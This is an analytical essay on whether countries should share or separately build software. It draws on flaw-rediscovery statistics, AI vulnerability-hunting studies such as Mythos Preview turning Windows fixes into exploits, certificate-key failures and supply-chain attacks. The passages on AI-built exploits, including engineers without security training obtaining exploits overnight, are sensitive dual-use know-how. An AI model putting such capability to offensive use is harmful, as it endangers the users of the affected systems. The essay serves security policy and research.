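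The best-known argument against relying on one kind of software came in September 2003 from Daniel Geer and six other security specialists. Windows then accounted for 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States, according to the market researcher IDC. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because the next machine was likely to run the same software. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach them all. The report recommended running more than one kind of system, as farmers grow more than one crop. The trade association that published it had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case. Geer lost his job at the security consultancy @Stake after the report appeared.

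Their argument exposes a weakness in the case for sharing, because a worm needs only one flaw. If each party finds half the flaws, an attacker holds on average only 0.5 usable flaws in the shared program, but still has a 39% chance of holding at least one, which would work in all ten countries. With separate programs, each country's program has hundreds of usable flaws, but no single flaw can stop all ten countries at once. Governments should mostly prefer the shared program if they fear spies, but they have reason to want some variety if they fear a worldwide worm.

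Geer and colleagues did not ask for a separate system in every country, however. Suppose there are two programs, each supported by five countries, and each party finds 10% of the flaws. In the model, an attacker who picks one program would have 59 usable flaws, and an attacker who divides the effort would have 30 in each. No flaw would affect more than five countries. For anyone worried about a targeted attack, two programs would be better than ten.

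Copies of a shared program can also differ from one another. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Microsoft announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist worms, and Geer felt "total vindication". An exploit that works on one machine may then fail on another, while a single fix still works on all of them. Scrambling makes an exploit harder to write but does not remove the flaw.

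### Separate teams, similar mistakes

Supporters of separate programs assume that teams working apart make different mistakes. Engineers who design safety systems have relied on the same assumption. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together.

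*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted, and then ran on a million more.

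Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual failure rates, only about 126 such tests would be expected. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

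The students came from two universities and had varied backgrounds, yet the shared faults involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes at the same points. National programming teams would face this too, because two countries that each write their own email server must both handle the same complicated message formats.

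The experiment is weaker evidence about security, because the programs had at most about 1,000 lines and the researchers counted wrong answers on random inputs, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Two programs may also mishandle the same message without the same exploit working on both. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had written that the method might still work, but less well than the theory predicted. By the same reasoning, a second independently written program gives a country some protection from other countries' flaws, but less than the model assumes.

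Writing a second version of a program used to cost about as much as writing the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to use large language models to write many programs from one specification, which could make national software much cheaper. But if ten countries use the same few models, their programs may share more mistakes than the 27 student-written programs in the 1986 experiment did. Nobody has yet repeated that experiment with model-written programs at the scale of a national office suite.

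### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Before AI, the best evidence on how often different people find the same flaw came from two studies published in 2017. They were meant to help governments decide whether to keep a flaw secret for spying or report it to the vendor, since secrecy is less risky when other people are unlikely to find the flaw.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private group whose work it considered similar to that of a state's hackers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) reported that outsiders had found and published about 0.87% of the group's flaws within 90 days, 5.7% within a year and 40% over the full 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

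RAND could compare the private collection only with flaws that became public. Böck, a security journalist, objected that the annual rate was impossible to know from such data, since criminals and other governments might secretly hold the same flaws. This is a fair objection to reading 5.7% as the chance that anyone else knows a flaw, so it is safer to treat the figure as a minimum.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two different parties reported the same flaw before its fix became public. Of the 2,679 flaws it examined, mostly of high or critical severity, 12.7% had duplicate reports. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL (2 of 57 flaws). OpenSSL's records were incomplete, however. They credited only Neel Mehta for Heartbleed, so that well-known double discovery was not counted. The rates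 also exclude anyone who found a flaw but did not report it.

If ten searchers together find 12.7% of the flaws that another party has found, each finds only about 1.4% of all the flaws. In the model, an attacker who targets one country then holds about 12 usable flaws if the code is shared and 13 if it is separate. An attacker who divides the effort among countries holds only about one flaw per country if the code is separate. Shared code is safer against this second attacker only if each searcher finds more than 22% of the flaws, and even RAND's figure of 40% over 14 years implies only about 5%. The 2017 evidence therefore suggests that pooling removed few of an attacker's flaws, which supports the critics of monoculture.

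The model also assumes that fixing flaws uses up the supply. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, doubted this and questioned whether looking for flaws was worth the effort if so many remained. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, found clear benefits, because each flaw found and fixed made the next one harder for attackers to find. But every new release adds flaws, so the ten countries would have to keep searching.

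### What AI has changed

In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, as saying that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Every day, different people were reporting the same flaw, which Tarreau said "never happened before". According to the kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found flaw on the same day.

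Other projects also receive duplicate reports. Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, which lets computers share files and printers, told a public security mailing list in May that perhaps a third of the valid flaws reported to the project arrived more than once, close to the 30% of duplicates that Akrites found among its first reports. Bagnall was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen independent groups report the same flaw while it was still confidential. These are mostly estimates by busy maintainers, and a higher duplicate rate may partly reflect more people searching. Still, a third is well above the 12.7% in the Harvard study, which covered longer periods.

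Controlled tests give a more mixed picture. AISLE, a security company, has used AI to find flaws in OpenSSL, curl and many other open-source programs. In *HoF-Bench*, a paper written largely by AISLE staff, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten small, cheap AI models could find 95 of those flaws again. The researchers told each model which files to examine but not what was wrong with them, and ran it four times. When the models first wrote themselves a briefing on the code, each found between 38 and 65 of the flaws. All ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11.

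Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in programs written in JavaScript or PHP, languages common in web applications. Nine of the 11 that they all missed were in C, the language of OpenSSL and most of the Linux kernel. If countries each write their own web-based office suite, their models and attackers' models may therefore find much the same flaws. In encryption libraries and operating systems, searchers are more likely to find different flaws, which makes pooling their findings more useful.

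Different AI models overlap much less in the harder flaws they find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three other models on six flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was known or thought to have found in operating systems and video software. Each model had three attempts per flaw and was told which file to read. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. The model identifiers in the paper suggest that the Claude and Kimi models dated from mid-2025, so newer models may do better.

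Simecek and colleagues chose flaws that an AI had already found, so their test probably overstates how much searchers overlap in general. Both tests also specified the right files, which a real search would have to find. As rough estimates of the share of flaws each party finds, the results are about 40% to 68% for the easier set and 11% for the harder one, on either side of the model's 22% turning point. AI may already have tipped the balance towards sharing for ordinary web software, but not for the hardest flaws in operating systems.

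There is little public data on real collisions, where separate parties find the same flaw. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the public ledger of flaws that Anthropic's models had found. Nearly five months after Project Glasswing began, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed and also listed 18 that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. An earlier post, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026), describes a similar case in which AISLE supplied a fix for an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic had by then reported only about 7% of its candidate flaws, so most possible collisions could not yet have shown up.

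### When everyone finds the same flaws

Overlap between searchers changes the model's results, but the effect depends on which searchers find the same flaws. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flaws are easy and each party finds 90 of them, while the other 900 are so hard that each party finds only 10. Each party still finds 100 flaws in total, and the attacker is now left with about 9 usable flaws in shared code and 19 in a single country's code. Sharing still halves the number, but the gap shrinks from 55 flaws to 10 because one competent national team can find most of the easy flaws by itself.

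If attackers and defenders use the same model, the defenders will tend to find what the attackers find, and the outcome depends on who acts first. If the ten countries all use the same model and the attacker uses a different one, ten searches of the shared program find no more than one search would, so sharing brings no benefit.

Countries that share code would find more flaws in it by searching with different models than by all using the same one. On HoF-Bench, one run of each of the four best models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four runs of the strongest model. Twelve runs split among three cheap models found 70, at about half the cost of the four runs of the strongest model. The gain from using different models is modest, but countries can get it without giving up their shared code.

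Repair may benefit less from such variety. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), 14 AI models tried to fix 15 real flaws. Several models usually fixed the same flaws, and only one flaw was fixed by just one model, so using more models would have repaired little more.

### When most flaws stay unfixed

In the model so far, every flaw a country finds gets fixed, but in 2026 maintainers were finding this hard to do. If they fix only 12% of the flaws found, ten countries that each find 10% of the 1,000 flaws in shared code still find 651 together, but only 78 get fixed. The attacker then keeps about 92 of 100 flaws, compared with about 99 against a country with its own program, so most of the advantage of sharing is gone.

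An attacker who divides the effort over ten separate programs holds only about 10 flaws per country, so splitting now protects countries better than sharing does. This holds even if each party finds half the flaws, which gives the attacker about 440 usable flaws in shared code, compared with 63 per country in separate code. Only an attacker who can fully search every program does better when the countries split, with about 470 flaws in each.

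Supporters of shared software therefore have to show that its flaws get fixed as well as found. Raising the repair rate in the shared program from 12% to 24% would leave the attacker with about 84 flaws, compared with about 89 if ten more countries joined the search and the repair rate stayed at 12%.

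## What AI and other testers find in closed and nationally supplied software

Calculations of what ten countries gain by sharing code assume that attackers can search national software for flaws as easily as any other software. A ministry might expect national software to be harder to search. Few people outside India have studied Zoho's email suite, and Zoho keeps its source code private, whereas anyone can read LibreOffice's. If attackers need to know a program well or read its code, an unfamiliar or closed program would be safer than its number of flaws suggests.

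Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, and many engineers apply the same rule to software. Secrecy did slow attackers down, because they had to work out what the hidden code did from the finished program, but AI can now do much of that work.

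### Old flaws in well-read code

OpenBSD is a free operating system known mainly for its security. In 1998 its developers added networking code with a flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network. Nobody reported the flaw for 27 years, although anyone could read the code. Claude Mythos Preview found it in early 2026.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they ran such searches at Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability and let it work alone. They gave each copy of the model a different file to start from, and another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the old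 flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that testers had tested with millions of random files. That flaw was less serious, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily have exploited it.

An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Mythos Preview improved most on its predecessor at this step. Using flaws already known in Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit by morning.

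These results come from Anthropic, which sells the model. When it published them, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues withheld most of the details. They published cryptographic fingerprints of their findings, which will let others confirm later that Anthropic already had them. They also hired outside specialists, who gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they checked.

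Anthropic has since also used newer models of the same class. Its public ledger, updated on 2 November, lists 37,966 candidate flaws found in open-source software over the previous twelve months (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. The April results are therefore hard to dismiss as exaggeration, although the firms work for Anthropic.

Several of the flaws affect software that governments have chosen for reasons of sovereignty. The ledger lists 12 CVE numbers for LibreOffice, all of medium severity, and two for flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take control of the machine. It also includes a flaw in PostgreSQL, in code that handles a type of encrypted connection added in 2019. Huawei's openGauss descends from a 2012 version of PostgreSQL, so it probably never had this flaw.

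### Windows without the source code

Makers of closed software give customers only the finished program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmers' notes or most of the names they gave to parts of the code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited new flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Windows, the most widely used of those operating systems, is closed. Few of those findings are public.

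In a later study, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft had fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The researchers gave each model only what an attacker could get on the day of the fix: the kernel files before and after it, the function names that Microsoft publishes, and Microsoft's short public notice. A standard tool had already turned the old files into rough, readable code and marked what had changed.

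Each model had three attempts per flaw against a machine running an unpatched version of Windows. It first had to crash the machine, which showed that it had located the flaw, and then go from an ordinary account to full control. The researchers reran each success on a fresh machine to rule out cheating.

| Model | Flaws it used to crash Windows (of 21) | Flaws it used to take full control |
|---|---|---|
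| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview caused its first crash after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. The eight complete exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, came close to completing one in several attempts, though the researchers had switched off its safeguards. In a similar test on 18 Firefox fixes, where the model could read the source code, Mythos Preview also built eight exploits. It succeeded almost as often without the source code (38% of the flaws) as with it (44%), though the comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws differ.

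Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those and took full control using one that Microsoft had placed in its lowest category. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Microsoft assumes human attackers when it rates flaws.

The study is limited evidence about secret code. The model could see from the fix where to look, so the test shows that AI can turn a repair into an attack without the source. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw in a closed program. Function names also helped the model, and a small national supplier may not publish them for its own product.

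Some closed software never leaves its maker's servers. Anyone can buy a Huawei phone and study HarmonyOS, but the Indian government's email runs on machines that Zoho manages. Outsiders can examine its web pages and phone apps but not the program on the server, so a criminal with a good AI model has much less to search. An intelligence service might still steal the code or recruit an employee who has it. It could then search the code thoroughly, while friendly researchers abroad would still have no access to it.

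### South Korea's compulsory banking programs

South Korea has the longest experience with nationally supplied security software. In the late 1990s, American export rules limited the strength of encryption in browsers sold abroad, so South Korea's information security agency developed its own cipher, SEED. Browsers did not support it, so banks had their customers install extra programs that did. The United States relaxed its rules in 2000, but the extra programs remained and their number grew. Korean banks and government websites still make visitors install local programs that encrypt what they type, check their certificates or block malware.

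In 2025 researchers from the security company Theori and three South Korean universities, including KAIST, published a study of seven widely used programs that South Koreans install for banking. They found 19 serious flaws. Some let an attacker record what a customer typed or steal the certificate that proved the customer's identity, and others let the attacker run code on the customer's computer. In a survey of 400 people, 97.4% had installed such programs for banking, and 59.3% of those did not know what the programs did. The researchers also inspected 48 computers and found an average of nine such programs on each, many in versions from 2022 or earlier.

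The researchers blamed the design more than careless programming. Browsers keep websites isolated from the rest of the computer. The Korean programs have to bypass that barrier to work, so a flaw in one of them can let a malicious website bypass it too. The makers fixed some of the flaws after the researchers reported them, but the design remains. The researchers recommended that banks return to the security features built into every browser.

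North Korean hackers had already exploited software of this kind. In November 2023 the British and South Korean cybersecurity authorities warned that North Korean hackers had used a previously unknown flaw in MagicLine4NX, a South Korean program for logging in with a certificate, to break into organisations through a news website that their staff visited. In April 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that the North Korean group Lazarus had attacked at least six South Korean organisations. The attackers exploited Innorix Agent, a South Korean file-transfer program, and appear to have exploited Cross EX, which makes banking security programs work in different browsers. While investigating, Kaspersky found another previously unknown flaw in Innorix Agent and reported it before seeing any attacker use it.

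Few people outside South Korea have a reason to install these programs, but that did not protect Koreans. Their most determined attackers had a strong reason to study the software, because a successful exploit would work on nearly any computer in the country. As far as is known, none of these attacks needed frontier AI. The Korean case is weaker evidence against national office suites, because a word processor does not have to break through the browser's defences. But the Korean programs were compulsory and their makers had little foreign competition, and a government that orders its staff to use one domestic product creates the same conditions.

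### National ciphers in shared libraries

A country can also add its own encryption to shared software. OpenSSL has included SM2, a Chinese standard for encryption and digital signatures, since 2018. In August 2021, almost three years after releasing the SM2 code, its maintainers fixed a high-severity flaw in it. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash a program that decrypted SM2 messages, or perhaps to change how the program behaved.

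In September 2025 OpenSSL's maintainers fixed another flaw, which on some processors could have revealed an SM2 private key to someone measuring how long calculations took. AISLE, which searches open-source code with AI, had reported it. The maintainers rated its severity only moderate because OpenSSL does not use SM2 certificates for ordinary web connections unless someone adds support for them. The people most likely to have added it are in China, so an AI company with no obvious stake in SM2 helped fix a flaw that mattered mainly there.

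The encryption library wolfSSL, common in small devices, had a similar problem with the South Korean cipher ARIA. Anthropic's ledger lists it as CVE-2026-5446, with medium severity. When wolfSSL encrypted web traffic with ARIA under an older version of the web's security protocol, it could repeat a number that must never occur twice with the same key. This repetition can let an eavesdropper learn what the messages contain.

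Of the 13 CVE numbers that the ledger lists for wolfSSL, only one concerns ARIA, so the entries don't support the conclusion that national ciphers bring bad code into shared libraries. The most serious flaw, rated critical, was in the code for a signature method that websites all over the world use, and it would have let an attacker forge a certificate for any site. These cases do show that a flaw can remain for years in code with few users, and that foreigners may still find it if the code is part of a library they already examine. Tongsuo, Ant Group's fork of OpenSSL that adds more Chinese encryption features, benefits from that outside examination only in the parts it still shares with OpenSSL.

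### An Indian supplier's keys

In October 2026 a mistake by the Indian company eMudhra exposed internet users around the world. eMudhra sells digital certificates, which websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Browser and operating-system makers keep lists of the companies whose certificates they accept. eMudhra joined these lists in 2018, partly because of its work for Digital India, the government's programme for online services, according to MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*.

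In April 2025 eMudhra created eight intermediate certificates for signing its customers' certificates. Each depends on a private key that should have been a random 384-bit number, far too large to guess. Three of the keys were 4, 56 and 115, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). Anyone who worked out the keys could pose as any website in the world. *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026) reports that six of the certificates were for websites and two were for signing programs. An attacker could therefore also have made malware look as though it came from a trusted publisher.

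eMudhra called the cause a flaw in one step of the procedure for creating the keys. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes a preliminary account by someone who appears to be an eMudhra employee, blaming the script that the company used that day. The company has hired the auditors KPMG to investigate. The keys had by then been in use for 18 months and had passed two independent audits.

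Someone who goes by the name Wayne found the eight keys, and Mozilla's *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026) names him as the original reporter. To prove that he had the keys, he used all eight to sign the message "We have a problem here", according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident. Mozilla received his report on Saturday 17 October at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's message to Mozilla's security mailing list, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th.

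There is no sign that Wayne needed frontier AI to find eMudhra's weak keys. Hanno Böck, the security journalist who questioned RAND's figures on secret flaws, says in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026) that an existing key-checking tool found them. Böck maintains a similar tool, badkeys. Eleven months earlier, a contributor had suggested that it look for keys made from very small numbers. Böck agreed and wrote a trial script that produced the key made from the number 4. He was already scanning a public database that held eMudhra's certificates, but he put the work off because he wanted a more elegant method than adding the small keys to his blocklist. He thinks Wayne probably did use AI, but to audit badkeys itself.

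After the first few days, the people still exposed were mostly those whose software keeps its own list of trusted companies. Such lists are built into programming tools, servers and devices, which often don't check whether a certificate has been withdrawn, and the certificates in this case were not due to expire until 2040. The developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, removed eMudhra's root certificates from their list on 21 October. But a Node.js program can also use the operating system's list, so Gascón wrote a further patch that rejects the eight keys wherever they appear (*Newsletter #017*, 2026). On 30 October Cloudflare was still counting exposed systems and looking for attempts to use the keys (*4 real?*, 2026).

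eMudhra says it has found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global market for website certificates, which brought in only 1% of its revenue. The matter did not end there: the headline of iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eight more of its certificate authorities had lost their validity and that Microsoft had withdrawn its trust.

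India's electronics ministry defended the company and accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering", while the government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned of possible financial fraud. A ministry that promotes national suppliers has a reason to play down their failures. Foreign browser makers, which did not share that reason, blocked the certificates before any Indian authority had commented publicly.

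If only Indian browsers had trusted eMudhra, the weak keys would have endangered only Indians, so a supporter of national software could reasonably object that the shared lists made things worse. But the certificates would then probably not have been in the public databases that outsiders like Böck and Wayne can scan, and the audits had already missed the problem twice. Another outsider, Google, had discovered in July 2014 that the National Informatics Centre, India's government IT agency, had issued unauthorised certificates for several Google websites.

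### Fewer known flaws or fewer people looking

The number of recorded flaws in a product depends on how hard people have looked for them, so it can mislead a government comparing products. Suppose researchers find 10% of the 1,000 flaws in a famous program and 1% of the 2,000 flaws in an obscure one. Public records will show 100 flaws in the first and 20 in the second, although the second has twice as many.

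The number of recorded flaws can rise quickly without the software getting worse. According to Gascón, the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after many JavaScript projects, had issued 146 CVE numbers in 2026 by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. JavaScript programs did not become fifty times more dangerous in a year, and some of the increase may come from more projects asking the foundation to number their flaws. Across all software, the number of CVE records was more than double the number at the same date in 2025. Anthropic's ledger has a similar bias because it covers only open-source code, so its 12 entries for LibreOffice and none for Microsoft Office do not show which is safer.

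Zoho's history shows how flaws in a closed product become public. Its ManageEngine division sells software for managing company computers worldwide. In September 2021 American agencies warned that state-backed hackers were exploiting a flaw in its password-reset tool. The International Committee of the Red Cross had not installed the fix, and attackers used the flaw to reach data on more than 515,000 people. Because ManageEngine has foreign customers, attackers had a reason to study its software, and researchers and government agencies abroad had a reason to investigate it and warn users. The Zoho email and office suite that Indian officials use is a different product and could be more or less secure.

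No published test seems to have given one AI model the same time and budget on Kylin and Windows, or on Zoho's suite and Microsoft's. Huawei regularly publishes bulletins of the flaws it has fixed in HarmonyOS, but these don't show how thoroughly anyone searched for others. Outsiders know most about openDesk, because other organisations use its components and researchers can test them separately. Those tests can miss flaws that arise where one program passes a user's login or files to another. Similarly, anyone can search the Linux kernel underneath Kylin, but far fewer people abroad read the Chinese additions.

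## Would national software have stopped the major supply-chain attacks?

Nobody has published a fair comparison of Kylin and Windows, but past incidents offer another way to test national software. Its supporters often cite supply-chain attacks, in which attackers reach victims through software the victims trust and install. For each major case, one can ask how the bad code got in, who found it, how the warning spread, and whether a country with its own software would have escaped. Two of the cases, Log4Shell and a flaw in Google's Brotli, began as accidents, but they reached users the same way the attacks did, inside components built into other products.

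### Poisoned updates

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sells Orion, a program that monitors computer networks and therefore has wide access to them. Hackers broke into the company in 2019 and planted a backdoor in the system that assembles Orion's updates. From 26 March 2020, SolarWinds sent customers the compromised update, signed with the company's own valid digital signature. About 18,000 organisations installed it. From these, the hackers chose targets that included nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The attack also affected six of the 14 EU institutions that used Orion. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Just Security describes the operation as among the most widespread and sophisticated ever mounted against the federal government.

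The US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from an Orion server in late May 2020, but neither its investigators nor SolarWinds worked out the cause, Wired reported in 2023. FireEye, an American security company that also used Orion, found the backdoor in December, after staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. On 13 December, 262 days after the first compromised updates, FireEye published technical details that others could use to detect the intrusion. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion the same day.

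A government with its own monitoring program would have escaped the Orion operation, but Russian hackers would probably still have taken an interest in it. France has a close equivalent of Orion in Centreon, made by a company in Paris. In February 2021 the French cybersecurity agency reported that hackers had broken into several French organisations, mostly IT providers, between late 2017 and 2020, and had planted backdoors on their Centreon servers. The campaign resembled earlier work by Sandworm, a Russian military hacking group. Centreon replied that the roughly 15 victims were running an open-source version it had stopped supporting years before. The agency found no sign that anyone had tampered with Centreon's updates, so the case is evidence that attackers will study national software too, but it doesn't show that a French vendor's updates are as easy to tamper with as Orion's.

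In 2017, attackers reached Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc, a domestic accounting program made by a small family firm in Kyiv. The Slovak security company ESET later found that they had tampered with at least three of its updates between April and June. On 27 June they used this access to release NotPetya, a program that destroyed the data on the machines it reached. Although M.E.Doc was a national product, the harm spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk, and the US government put the damage at about $10 billion. In November 2020, a month before the SolarWinds news, ESET also reported that North Korea's Lazarus group had delivered malware through VeraPort, a South Korean program that installs the security software banks require.

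A national vendor has fewer customers, so an attacker who poisons its updates reaches fewer machines, but there are also usually fewer people to notice the attack. FireEye caught the SolarWinds hackers because it used the same product as the agencies they were targeting, and few national products have a leading security company among their customers. An open-source monitoring tool avoids part of the problem because a ministry can compile the program itself instead of depending on a vendor's build system, though it then has to protect its own build system.

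### Honest mistakes in shared libraries

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a record of events. In 2013 its developers accepted a contributed feature that could let a stranger take control of a machine, and nobody reported the flaw for eight years. On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company in China, reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Log4j. China's industry ministry later punished his employer for not telling the ministry in time. The flaw, named Log4Shell, became public on 9 December. Apache published a fix within a day and three more corrected versions before the end of the month. The network company Cloudflare found attempts to use the flaw from as early as 1 December.

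Google counted more than 35,000 Java packages that depended on the flawed Log4j code, about 8% of the main public library. Most of them didn't use Log4j directly but included another component that did. A national accounting or tax program written in Java could have contained the flawed code in the same way, without its developers choosing to use Log4j.

A national product would have escaped the flaw only if it happened not to use the affected versions of Log4j. Programs in other languages were unaffected, as were Java programs that used a different logging library. So were those still using the previous generation of Log4j, which had received no fixes since 2015 and had other flaws. A country could have written its own logging library, but the Alibaba engineer who reported the Log4j flaw would then have had no reason to check it for flaws.

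The Brotli flaw of October 2026 allows a sharper test, because researchers checked which versions of the same program escaped. Brotli is Google's open-source software for compressing web pages. The flaw had been in its decoder, which unpacks the data, since a 2018 release, and an attacker could use specially prepared data to crash a program or take it over. Khai Tran and Sylvie Mayer of OpenAI Codex Security, OpenAI's project for finding flaws with AI, reported it to the developers of Node.js, according to *Brotli flaw CVE-2026-111497 hits Node.js, Python and Bun*, a news item on the technology site VPNLab. Node.js made the flaw public on 21 October, and it was soon nicknamed Node2Shell.

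Google's developers had already changed the faulty code on 27 February, but without issuing a new version or a warning. OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026) points out that anyone comparing versions of the public code could have learned of the flaw eight months before its users did. The note attached to the change, "Detect and report invalid stream earlier", gave no hint of a security problem. OpenNET's *Критическая уязвимость в декодировщике Brotli* (2026), a Russian technology report, dates OpenAI's discovery to February as well. If that is right, someone knew of the danger for eight months, but it is unclear whether Google's developers understood then what they had fixed.

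Once the flaw had a name, warnings crossed borders within days, though unevenly. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, showed on 22 October that two Python packages contained the same decoder. Many scanning tools still missed them because the CVE record named only Google's own project, according to Broccoli2Shell (2026), an unsigned website about the flaw. Japan's national response team issued its alert on 26 October, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *圧縮ソフト「Brotli」に深刻な欠陥 米政府が悪用を確認、Node.jsなどに影響* (2026). By then the security company ELLIO had recorded real attempts to exploit it, according to Zorz's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026).

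The decoder is small and easy to copy, so developers had put it into web servers, databases, video software and programming tools. Each copy needed its own repair. On 24 October, Broccoli2Shell still listed Microsoft's .NET, which many Windows programs run on, as unrepaired. Microsoft had patched it by the 26th, according to *Node2Shell* (Kovacs, 2026). The default package collection for Bazel, Google's tool for building programs, held five versions of Brotli, all vulnerable. Its team added a repaired version on the 26th, but projects set to use an older one kept building with the flaw.

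National products use the same components. Zoho built its browser, Ulaa, on Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, and VPNLab's report lists Chromium among the programs that needed a fix. Germany's openDesk includes CryptPad, a French editor whose server runs on Node.js. Rapid7, a security company quoted by Zorz, stressed that a program containing the decoder is exposed only if it unpacks data that an attacker controls. It was also hard to find out which products contained the decoder.

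The programs that escaped used decoders rewritten in another programming language. According to Broccoli2Shell, the Java, JavaScript and C# versions could not reach the error, and a Rust version caught it and stopped safely. The Go version contained the same logic error but would only have crashed. Software diversity therefore helped here, more than the 1986 experiment with student programmers would suggest. But none of these versions was a national project. Developers wrote them because they preferred other languages, and anyone in the world can use them.

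Whether a national fork of Brotli was vulnerable would have depended on how its maintainers updated it. A team that regularly rebuilt from Google's latest code would have been safe from February without knowing it. A team that applied only announced security fixes, as many do to save work, would have stayed vulnerable until October. A fork frozen before 2018 would also have avoided this flaw, but it would have kept all its other bugs that Google had fixed since.

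### XZ and the benefit of being late

An impostor using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, and the first compromised version came out on 24 February 2024. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on machines that accepted remote logins, which includes most servers. Andres Freund, a German engineer working for Microsoft in San Francisco, was testing a database when he noticed that logging in to his machine took about half a second too long. He warned a public mailing list on 29 March.

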